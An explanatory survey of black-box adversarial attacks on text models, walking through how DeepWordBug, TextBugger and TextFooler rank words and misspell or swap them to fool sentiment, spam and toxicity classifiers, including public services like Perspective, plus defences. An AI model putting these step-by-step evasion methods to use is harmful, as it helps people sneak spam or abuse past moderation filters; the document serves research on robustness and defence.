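# Black-Box Adversarial Text: Attacks on Classifiers, Translation and Reading-Comprehension Models, and the Biases They Reveal

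## What is an adversarial text, and what can a black-box attacker see?

An adversarial text is writing that someone has altered so that a language model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. The broader term, adversarial example, comes from image recognition, where researchers found that tiny changes to a photograph's pixels, often too small for anyone to see, could make a neural network mislabel it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) illustrates this with a picture whose label goes from "tiger cat" to "bus". With text, attackers change letters, swap words or add sentences. In a black-box attack, they can't see inside the model, so they send it inputs and look at the outputs.

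Examples from three tasks show what such an attack looks like. In text classification, a model assigns each text a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, correctly labelled it negative. Changing "film" to "films" switched the label to positive.

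In machine translation the output is a whole sentence. Suppose a system renders the German "Der Hund schläft auf dem Sofa" as "the dog is sleeping on the sofa". An attacker swaps two letters and sends "Der Hnud schläft auf dem Sofa". A German reader barely slows down, but a system with no idea what a "Hnud" is may copy the word into the English or put some other animal on the sofa. (This example is invented, and it will come back below.)

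Reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a passage. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) gave a model a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks and asked who had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The model correctly answered John Elway. When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

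### A definition from images, and why it bends for text

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, start from the definition that image researchers use. Call the classifier F and the original input x. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ F(x), where x′ = x + Δx and ‖Δx‖ₚ < ε.

Under this formula, the output changes while the alteration Δx stays smaller than some allowance ε. The formula leaves out another condition, that x′ must still have the same right answer as x. Images meet this condition more or less automatically, because an alteration nobody can see won't change anyone's mind about what the picture shows.

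The symbol ‖Δx‖ₚ stands for a family of distances. If an attacker changes the brightness values of a three-pixel image from (100, 100, 100) to (101, 99, 102), on a scale that runs to 255, the L₀ distance is the number of changed pixels, which is 3. The L₂ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(1² + 1² + 2²), or about 2.4. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, which is 2. Whichever distance the attacker uses, a small value means the picture looks the same.

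None of this carries over to writing. A model may store "film" as entry 412 in its vocabulary and "films" as entry 9,033, but the difference between those numbers is meaningless. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) identifies two difficulties. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two words or sentences, and even with such a measure, minimising the distance usually requires gradients with respect to the input, which exist only where the input can vary smoothly. An attacker can instead take a word's embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents it, and change it slightly. But the new numbers will usually not correspond to any word, and Gao and colleagues point out that the nearest real word may be unrelated to the one it replaces.

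A more basic problem is that readers notice changes in text, and even a small one can change the meaning. "The film is now funny" and "the film is not funny" differ by one letter. An attacker can assume that a small change to an image leaves the right answer unchanged, but has to ensure this separately for text. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) therefore requires an adversarial text to read fluently and keep its original label, as well as fool the classifier and resemble the original.

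Morris and colleagues replace F(x′) ≠ F(x) with a goal function, a yes-or-no test of whether the attack achieved its aim. They replace the single distance with a set of constraints, also yes-or-no tests, in four groups: meaning, grammar, overlap of characters or word sequences, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Their running example is Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" satisfies both but still looks wrong to anyone who knows roughly when Shakespeare lived. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs good grammar, but someone sharing a pirated document may not care how odd it looks, because its readers know it has been altered.

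Replacing the condition F(x′) ≠ F(x) matters most for translation, because a sentence has many good translations, so a changed output does not prove an error.

A change that preserves a text's meaning can still change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. An adversarial example therefore has to preserve the answer people would give, a requirement known as validity. Researchers dispute how often published attacks meet it.

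### What the attacker sees, and what the attacker wants

Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by the information they use. A gradient-based attack uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would grow if each number in the input moved slightly. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack. A score-based attack uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. A label-only attack (they call it decision-based, and many papers say hard-label) uses only the final answer. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model that they can fully inspect, and hopes the examples also work on the target.

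Scores give an attacker much more information than labels do. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.94 probability of being positive. Deleting one word lowers the probability to 0.71, while deleting a different word instead lowers it only to 0.93. After those two queries (a query is one input sent and one output returned), a score-based attacker knows which of the two words to target. A label-only attacker has seen "positive" both times, and has almost nothing to guide the search until a change pushes the probability below one half and flips the label.

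The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses coarser categories. It describes a black-box attacker as someone who knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. The reply to a query can be either a label or a confidence value, so both score-based and label-only attacks count as black-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, hold data resembling the training set. A transfer attack that relies on such data would be gray-box.

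Anyone outside the company that runs a model ordinarily has only black-box access to it. Gao and colleagues give the example of Perspective, a Google service that rated how toxic a comment was. Anybody could submit text to it, but nobody outside Google could inspect the model. Label-only attacks also matter, according to Brendel and colleagues, because some defences only hide the gradient. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the model looks robust even though it is still vulnerable.

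An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong output, F(x′) ≠ F(x), while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, F(x′) = t. These goals are equivalent when there are only two classes, but not when there are more. Translation allows a wider range of goals. Morris and colleagues mention attacks that try to change every word of the output and attacks that try to insert a chosen keyword into it.

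Spammers were attacking text classifiers long before anyone attacked neural networks with misspellings. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and an adversary who knows everything about it. The filter was naive Bayes, which in effect gives each word a weight based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. Before any attack, it missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 well-chosen innocent words to each message, and 408 when the adversary could only swap words for synonyms. A filter designed to account for the added words missed only 93. But real spammers do not have the filter's weights, and *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped that assumption. Its attacker submits messages and learns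 only whether each one counts as spam, which makes this an early label-only attack. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also by Lowd and Meek, measures how many added words an attacker needs with and without test messages. To get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, an attacker who sent no test messages needed 112 "good words", picked by comparing public word counts. About 3,000 test messages cut that to 59 words, and about 62,000 cut it to 29. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was to retrain the filter often.

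### Words, characters and pieces of words

The effect of a small change to a text depends on the units the model reads. A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary, with one embedding for each word, and it maps every word outside the vocabulary to a single shared entry, the unknown token. DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues, exploits this. They use the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart". If an attacker misspells the last word as "herat", the model receives "my" followed by the unknown token and loses the most positive word in the review, unless the vocabulary happens to include the Afghan city of Herat. Misspellings usually fall outside the vocabulary because it contains so few of the possible strings. There are 26⁵, or nearly 12 million, five-letter strings, while a vocabulary might hold some tens of thousands of words of all lengths.

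A character-level model takes each letter as a unit. It needs no unknown token for ordinary misspellings, since "herat" contains the same five letters as "heart". But it still has to learn to treat the two spellings alike, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

Most current language models split text into subword tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that can be combined to form any word. "Heart" is common enough to be a single token, while "herat" might be split into "her" and "at". A word-level model would treat the misspelling as an unknown word, but a subword model receives two familiar tokens with unrelated associations and has to infer the intended word from context.

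### Measuring an attack

Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the most common measure of how much an attacker changed a text. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The distance from "film" to "films" is 1. The distance from "heart" to "herat" is 2, because swapping neighbouring letters counts as two changes. Edit distance doesn't account for meaning, so "now" and "not" are also just 1 apart.

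Two standard figures measure the damage an attack does to a classifier. The attack success rate is the share of correctly labeled texts that the attack turns into errors, and accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the model still labels correctly. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack turns 720 of those 900 into errors. The attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%, and accuracy under attack is 180/1,000, or 18%. If a weaker model starts with 600 correct labels and loses 480, the attack success rate is again 80%, but accuracy under attack is only 12%. A reader who has just one of these figures therefore needs the original accuracy as well. The reader also needs to know the constraints on the attack, since an attacker free to write anything can succeed nearly every time.

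Answers to questions can be partly right, and F1 gives credit for that. It combines precision, the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model returns "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. An answer of "Jeff Dean" scores 0. Jia and Liang define adversarial accuracy as the average F1 score over the test questions after the adversary alters them. Four questions with scores of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 would give 0.45, which papers usually print as 45.

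BLEU does a similar job for translation. It compares the system's output with a human reference translation and asks what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference. Call these shares p₁ to p₄. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise. Return to the German dog. The reference is "the dog is sleeping on the sofa", and the attacked system writes "the Hnud is sleeping on the sofa". Six of its seven words match, four of six pairs, three of five triples and two of four runs of four. The result is about 0.64, or 64 on the usual scale of 100. Had the system got the dog right and written "floor" for "sofa", the score would have been 81, only because a wrong word at the end of a sentence breaks up fewer runs than one near the start. Researchers normally compute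 BLEU over a whole test set, where such accidents partly even out. But it remains a count of matching strings, and a fall in BLEU does not reveal whether the system lost a trivial word or the point of the sentence.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

Most of the attacks so far exploit oversensitivity, where a change that should not matter alters the model's output. Jia and Liang drew attention to the opposite fault, which they called overstability, where the model misses a change that does matter. They illustrate it with two sentences, one about Tesla moving to the city of Chicago in 1880 and the other about Tadakatsu moving to the city of Chicago in 1881. The sentences describe different events, but a model that matches words may treat them as equivalent because they share most of their words.

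The Jeff Dean sentence works this way. It mentions a quarterback, a bowl and a Roman numeral, but nearly everything in it is wrong for the question, including the name of the game, so an attentive reader rejects it. The model failed because it was not sensitive enough to the difference between "Super Bowl XXXIII" and "Champ Bowl XXXIV", not because it overreacted to a trivial edit.

A single model can be both oversensitive and overstable. A classifier might change its prediction because of the word "films" and also ignore the "not" in "not funny". The two faults call for different attacks. To expose oversensitivity, the attacker must keep the meaning the same, which is hard because, as Jia and Liang observe, most edits to a sentence change its meaning. To expose overstability, the attacker changes the meaning on purpose. Whether the example is fair then depends on whether the new sentence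 contradicts the correct answer, not on edit distance. The Jeff Dean sentence adds more than 60 characters to the paragraph but leaves the correct answer intact. If it had put Dean in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, the question would have had two answers, and choosing Dean would not have been a mistake.

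## How can a few misspellings change a classifier's verdict?

Misspelling a word effectively deletes it for a word-level classifier, which receives the unknown token instead, though people can still read the word. The attacker still has to find the words whose deletion is most likely to change the verdict. DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues that turned "heart" into "herat", finds them by querying the classifier and reading the probabilities it returns, which makes it a score-based attack.

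### Scoring the words

The attack begins by estimating how much the classifier depends on each word. Let the text be x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let F be the probability that the classifier gives to its original label. Gao and colleagues propose four scores. The replace-1 score swaps one word for the unknown token and measures how far the probability falls:

R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ).

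The temporal head score uses only the beginning of the text. It compares the beginning that ends with the word and the beginning that stops just before it:

THS(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

This suits a recurrent network, which takes in a text one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. But it ignores everything after the word, and the "not" in "not bad" means little until "bad" arrives. The temporal tail score therefore does the same with the end of the text:

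TTS(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ).

The combined score adds the two, with a weight λ that the attacker chooses:

CS(xᵢ) = THS(xᵢ) + λ × TTS(xᵢ).

Suppose a classifier gives the review "slow but truly moving" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and gives an empty text 0.50. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) Replacing the four words in turn with the unknown token yields 0.95, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.30. The beginnings "slow", "slow but" and "slow but truly" get 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. The endings "moving", "truly moving" and "but truly moving" get 0.85, 0.93 and 0.92. With λ = 1, the scores are:

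| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 | 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02 | −0.32 |
| but | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.92 − 0.93 = −0.01 | 0.14 |
| truly | 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 | 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10 | 0.93 − 0.85 = 0.08 | 0.18 |
| moving | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 | 0.80 |

All four scores rank "moving" first. The second-ranked word is "but" under the replace-1 and head scores and "truly" under the other two. "Slow" ranks last because the review would look even more positive without it.

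The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. For n words, the replace-1 score takes n + 1 queries, one for the original and one for each word, and the combined score takes about twice as many. The median email in Gao and colleagues' spam collection has 150 words, so replace-1 takes 151 queries. They note that a recurrent network computes all the head scores in a single pass, but an outside attacker can't collect those intermediate results and has to send each beginning of the text separately.

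### Spending the edit budget

The attacker then goes down the ranking and misspells one word after another, using one of four edits: swapping two neighbouring letters, substituting a random letter, deleting a letter or inserting one. "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". A swap adds 2 to the edit distance, and each of the other edits adds 1. The attack stops when the total reaches a fixed limit, ε.

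In the invented example, a budget of 1 is enough to flip the label to negative. The attacker writes "moxing", and the model receives "slow but truly" followed by the unknown token. The attacker already knows from the replace-1 queries that this input scores 0.30. Against a word-level model, the replace-1 score exactly predicts the effect of the first misspelling, unless the new string is also in the vocabulary.

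The published algorithm never checks whether the label has flipped, so it always uses its full budget, which is 30 tokens in the main experiments. With one letter substituted per word, that means 30 misspelled words. Against a character-level model, where each character is a token, it means 30 changed characters.

### What thirty edits did

Gao and colleagues ran the attack on eight datasets: product and restaurant reviews from Amazon and Yelp (two sets each), AG's News, encyclopedia entries from DBPedia, questions from Yahoo! Answers, and emails from Enron mixed with spam. They attacked a word-level LSTM (a recurrent network that here read each text in both directions) and a character-level CNN (which slides small filters along the letters). They compared their word scores with random selection and with a white-box method that picks the words with the largest gradients. The table gives the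 relative loss of accuracy, averaged over the eight datasets. A fall from 90% to 45% counts as a 50% loss.

| How the attack chose its targets | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Gradient (white-box) | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The paper's headline losses of 68% and 48% come from using the most effective scoring method for each model, which was the tail score for the LSTM and replace-1 for the CNN. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which method would work best, though replace-1 would have been a safe choice. The head score did no better against the CNN than picking characters at random.

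One number in the gradient row is wrong. The paper reports that the gradient method lowers the LSTM's accuracy on AG's News from 90.5% to 48.5%, but it lists the loss as 10.13%. The correct loss is (90.5 − 48.5)/90.5, or 46%. The row below also lists 10.13%, which matches the accuracies there, so the number was probably copied by mistake. If the accuracies are right, the gradient method's average loss is 21.0% rather than 16.5%, still far below every DeepWordBug score on that model.

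The attack with full access to the model does worse than the one without, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. A likely reason is that the gradient describes the effect of shifting a word's embedding slightly, whereas a misspelling replaces the embedding with the unknown token's. Replace-1 tests that replacement directly.

The average Enron message has 190 words, so 30 edits misspell about 16% of them, the figure the paper quotes. The average AG's News item has only 41 words, so the same number of edits misspells roughly three words in four, which is more than a few. The LSTM's accuracy on AG's News fell to 24.8% when the attack chose words using the combined score, about what guessing among four topics would give, but stayed at 89.3% when it chose words at random. If random choice really did make 30 of the 41 words unrecognisable, the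 other 11 were nearly always enough to identify the topic, and the attack succeeded by picking the right 30. Smaller budgets also worked, and Gao and colleagues report that many texts fooled the model after five edits.

The results for the character-level model are more surprising, since it doesn't need an unknown token and researchers often chose such models to cope with misspellings. Its accuracy on AG's News fell from 90.0% to 30.8% with replace-1. It fell less on DBPedia, from 98.4% to 74.9%, and on the Enron emails, from 95.6% to 76.4%.

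For the word-level model, different kinds of misspelling gave similar results, except for swaps, which count double toward the edit limit. The model was about equally vulnerable with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words. Ignoring uncertain predictions would not have helped, because on the Enron data the model gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9 for 90% of the successful adversarial examples.

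The altered texts also transferred to other models. Gao and colleagues built four word-level LSTMs that differed in whether they read forwards only or in both directions, and in whether they started from random embeddings or from GloVe, a published set of word vectors. Texts made against one of these models cut the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. All four replace a misspelled word with the unknown token, so misspelling the important words removes them from every model's input. These results are therefore little evidence that the texts would transfer to a model that reads letters.

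The obvious remedy is a spelling corrector. Gao and colleagues put an off-the-shelf one in front of an LSTM that labelled 88.45% of unaltered news items correctly. (The attack had brought it down to between 12% and 15%, whichever edit it used.)

| Edits to each chosen word | Accuracy with the corrector |
|---|---|
| One inserted letter | 82.07% |
| One swap | 77.34% |
| One substituted letter | 74.85% |
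| One deleted letter | 62.43% |
| Two substituted letters | 54.54% |
| Two deleted letters | 33.67% |

Deleting letters does the most damage, perhaps because the remaining letters could fit more dictionary words. This ambiguity affects people too. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which swapped letters slowed readers by only about 11%, but a text with two letters missing from most of its words is harder to read.

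Adversarial training on 20,000 altered texts and their originals raised accuracy on altered texts from about 12% to 62% and slightly lowered accuracy on normal texts. A word-level model still can't recognize the misspelled words after this training, so it presumably learned to make better use of the words the attack leaves unchanged.

### The unknown token as evidence of spam

A model learns from where the unknown token occurs, as it does with any other token. Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown tokens in the Enron data were in spam. For a filter trained on those emails, a misspelling therefore removes whatever the original word contributed and adds a token that the filter has learned to associate with spam.

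Naive Bayes, the simple spam filter described earlier, shows how strong the association could be. It starts with the odds that a message is spam and multiplies them, for each word w, by P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate). Suppose that spam and legitimate mail each contain N tokens in total, and that U tokens across the two are unknown. Then

P(unknown | spam) / P(unknown | legitimate) = (0.7U/N) / (0.3U/N) = 7/3.

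Each unknown token multiplies the odds of spam by 7/3, or about 2.3, so five of them multiply the odds by about 69. A message that began at 50 to 1 against being spam would end at 69 to 50 in favour, even if the five original words had carried no information. This assumes that spam and legitimate messages contain equal numbers of tokens in total. If spam accounted for 60% of all tokens, the factor for each unknown token would be only about 1.6. The model under attack was an LSTM, which doesn't multiply odds in this way, so this calculation only illustrates the bias.

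The bias makes the attack more effective in one direction. Gao and colleagues conclude that it is better at making legitimate email look like spam than at making spam look legitimate, which is what a spammer would need. In one of their examples, a polite question about gas pipelines, the model classified the original as legitimate and the altered version as spam, both with full confidence. The attack had misspelled 14 of the message's 23 words, so that it began "sujbect woulg yuo hvae".

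A colleague at Enron would have recognised the question, but might also have wondered whether someone had broken into the sender's account. Bad spelling is some evidence of spam, since spammers misspell words to get past filters. Lowd and Meek saw a similar effect when padding spam with random dictionary words made the filter more likely to flag it. The unknown token is still a statistical shortcut. It predicts spam in this dataset, but a word-level model uses it for both a deliberate misspelling and the name of a new client.

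### Tests on public services

The experiments above used models that the researchers had trained themselves, but others attacked services that companies offered to the public. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested Perspective, a toxicity rater from Google and its unit Jigsaw. On 24 February 2017, soon after Perspective's demonstration page went up, they took nine sample phrases from the page and misspelled or broke up the insulting words by hand. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Swapping two letters lowered the score for "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%.

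Because each of the nine phrases was edited until its score dropped, they show that the weakness existed but not how common it was. Most misspelled words and random strings received the same score, 34%, as one would expect if the model received them all as the same unknown token. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the nine phrases, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. "It's not stupid and wrong" still got 83%. The model was therefore oversensitive to the spelling of an insult and overstable when the insult was negated, as a model might be if it reacted mainly to the presence of certain words.

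*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tested many more services and models, ten for sentiment and five for toxicity, and measured success rates. Its black-box attack ranks the sentences by importance, then the words within them. For each important word it tries four character changes and one substitution of a similar word, and keeps whichever lowers the classifier's confidence most. Unlike DeepWordBug, it stops as soon as the label flips. It also stops if a separate model rates the altered text as too different in meaning from the original. The table shows some of the attack success rates, using long film reviews for sentiment and Wikipedia comments for toxicity.

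| Target | Task | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | sentiment | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | sentiment | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| IBM Watson | sentiment | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Google Cloud NLP | sentiment | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| ParallelDots | toxicity | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Google Perspective | toxicity | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
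| IBM Classifier | toxicity | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |

The film reviews average 216 words, so 1.2% is two or three words, which is much closer to "a few misspellings" than 30 words in a 41-word news item. The comparison with DeepWordBug is a little unfair, because Li and colleagues let it alter 10% of the words and choose its edits at random, while their own attack tests each edit before using it. Still, both attacks did far better than misspelling random words. When Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words in tests on their own models, at most 2.7% of the predictions changed.

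Li and colleagues also checked whether people could still understand the altered texts. They showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to 297 paid workers, who gave the intended label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. The attack therefore reduced the classifiers' accuracy much more than people's. The workers spotted about 30% of the errors the attack had introduced and 38% of those already in the texts.

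TextBugger's attacks transferred less well between models than DeepWordBug's. Texts made to fool the researchers' own models also fooled the public sentiment services between 15% and 40% of the time, and the toxicity services between 23% and 54%. The stopping rule probably explains part of the gap. TextBugger stops as soon as it fools one model, whereas DeepWordBug keeps misspelling words until it reaches its edit limit, and those extra errors may fool the next model.

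A commercial spelling checker cut TextBugger's success against Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%, and against Amazon's service from 100% to 20.8%. Adversarial training helped the researchers' own toxicity models even more. Before retraining, the attack succeeded on 82.5% to 94.8% of texts. Afterward, the models misclassified 11.0% to 27.6% of altered texts. An attacker who can query the retrained model might do better by searching for its new weak points.

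Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective's operators updated the model without version numbers, so researchers can't repeat these tests on the same model or reproduce other published results. The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### What subword tokens changed

With subword tokens, an ordinary misspelling no longer turns a word into an unknown token, so the attacker loses a reliable way of deleting words. But the misspelling still changes how the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides the word. For example, "herat" is split into "her" and "at".

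Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, argue that a fixed subword vocabulary remains vulnerable to misspellings and disguised words. Their replacement model for Perspective reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them. It went into service in December 2021 for ten new languages, not including English. They tested it on English comments in which they replaced up to half of the characters with look-alikes. It performed much like the subword models on unaltered text and better than all of them at every level of replacement, although its own performance also declined.

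After further training on comments with 30% of the characters disguised, the byte-level model recovered completely, to an AUC-ROC of 86.0. AUC-ROC is the chance, in percent, that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Reading bytes helped, but the same training also closed most of the gap for a subword model, mT5-small, which reached 84.5, 2.1 points below its result on clean text.

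Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested whether a model can learn that different splits spell the same word. They changed how words were split but kept every letter the same. For instance, they might feed in "probable" as "prob" and "able", although the tokenizer would normally keep it whole. For each layer of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, they measured how far the unusual split moved the internal representation at the end of the prompt. Over the course of training, this shift shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The shift caused by misspellings followed the same pattern. The model had therefore learned to treat different splits of a word partly alike, without any training aimed at this.

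Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, traced several kinds of noise through four versions of GPT-2 (2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models. In one test, they had the smallest GPT-2 continue a passage before and after they corrupted it, and measured the edit distance between the two continuations on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Keyboard typos in 5% of the characters gave a distance of 0.51, and replacing 5% of the tokens with random ones gave 0.18. These results don't show that typos do more harm than random tokens, because the rates aren't comparable. If each character has a 5% chance of a typo, a five-letter word has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of containing at least one. Edit distance also doesn't show whether the continuation got worse.

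Inside GPT-2, typos and random character changes also disturbed the layers' representations more than other kinds of noise did. Chan and colleagues warn that part of this effect arises because the noise changes how words are split into tokens. This shifts later words to different positions, so the comparison no longer matches each word with itself. Typos also affected attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Heads that normally continue repeated sequences tended to spread their attention more widely when the text contained typos, though the correlation was modest (0.31). To find out which heads cause the errors, the researchers would have to put clean activations back into the corrupted run. They did that only for noise that keeps the number of tokens the same, which typos often don't.

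Typos affect a model's answers more on some tasks than on others. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), 10% noise barely affected Qwen models on XNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, their accuracy fell from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at 70% noise. One explanation is that a text usually contains several clues to its label, so a model can miss one and still classify the text correctly, whereas mistaking "fewer" for "more" in a word problem leads to a wrong answer.

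Compressing a model doesn't seem to make it more sensitive to typos and other noise. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) asked LLaMA-3-8B general-knowledge questions with 15 kinds of noise, including typos such as "teh". Versions that store each parameter in only 4 bits handled the noise about as well as the full model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most studies of typos cover only English. People who type Japanese or Chinese usually enter the sound of a word and choose from characters that software proposes, so a slip can produce a correctly written but wrong word. Editing English letters doesn't reproduce this kind of error.

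The typos in these recent task tests are random. Random misspellings did little harm to the classifiers of 2018 either, but the same models failed badly when an attacker chose which words to misspell. Good results on random typos therefore don't show that a large language model would withstand an attacker with a few hundred queries. Chan and colleagues directly compared chosen and random changes, though they replaced whole tokens and used a white-box attack. Replacements chosen with the help of the gradient disrupted the output more than random ones at the same positions in all six models.

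## How does an attack find replacement words or sentences that fool a classifier?

Readers notice misspellings, and spelling correctors often repair them. An attacker who swaps in real words avoids both problems, but finding those words is harder because each one must fit the sentence, keep its meaning and push the classifier toward a wrong label.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits such attacks into four parts. The goal function and the constraints are the yes-or-no tests described earlier, which check whether the attack has worked and whether the altered text is acceptable. The transformation is the set of changes the attack may try, such as swapping letters or replacing a word with a synonym. The search method decides which changes to try, and in what order. DeepWordBug's goal, for example, is a wrong label. Its transformation consists of four letter edits, its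 constraint is the limit on edit distance, and its search works down a ranked list of words. *TextAttack* sorts 16 published attacks this way, and eight of them also search down a ranked list of words. Those eight differ mainly in where they get their replacements and how strictly they check them.

An attack needs a search method because it can't try every combination of replacements. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). A 20-word review with ten synonyms for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ altered versions.

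### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a score-based attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. It first ranks the words by deleting each one in turn. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the classifier gives to the original label Y of the text X. If deleting the word w leaves the label unchanged, the word's importance is the fall in that probability:

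I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If the deletion flips the label to some other label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)].

With only two labels, Z gains whatever Y loses, so the second formula doubles the score of any word whose deletion flips the label.

Morris and colleagues give a short example. A BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless", and the classifier then rated the review negative with 100% confidence. The steps in between might have looked like this (the probabilities in the table are invented):

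| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.40 | 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18 |
| performance | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| by | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| the | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| actor | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The attacker has now used six queries, one for the original and one for each deletion. Replacing function words such as "by" and "the" would break the grammar, so TextFooler drops them from the list and starts with "perfect".

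TextFooler looks for replacements among the 50 nearest neighbours of "perfect" in an embedding space. In ordinary embeddings, words that occur in similar contexts lie close together, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and keeps only neighbours that score above 0.7. Suppose 12 of the 50 do. A part-of-speech tagger then removes any that aren't adjectives, leaving nine. TextFooler puts each of the nine into the sentence and compares the result with the original, using a separate model that turns a whole sentence into a single vector. Suppose five are close enough to keep. None of these steps queries the classifier, because they all run on the attacker's own computer.

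The attacker now sends the five remaining versions to the classifier. Suppose "flawless", "faultless" and "ideal" leave the review positive, while "spotless" and "immaculate" make it negative. TextFooler picks whichever of these two keeps the sentence closer to the original, here "spotless", and stops. The attack has taken 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 queries.

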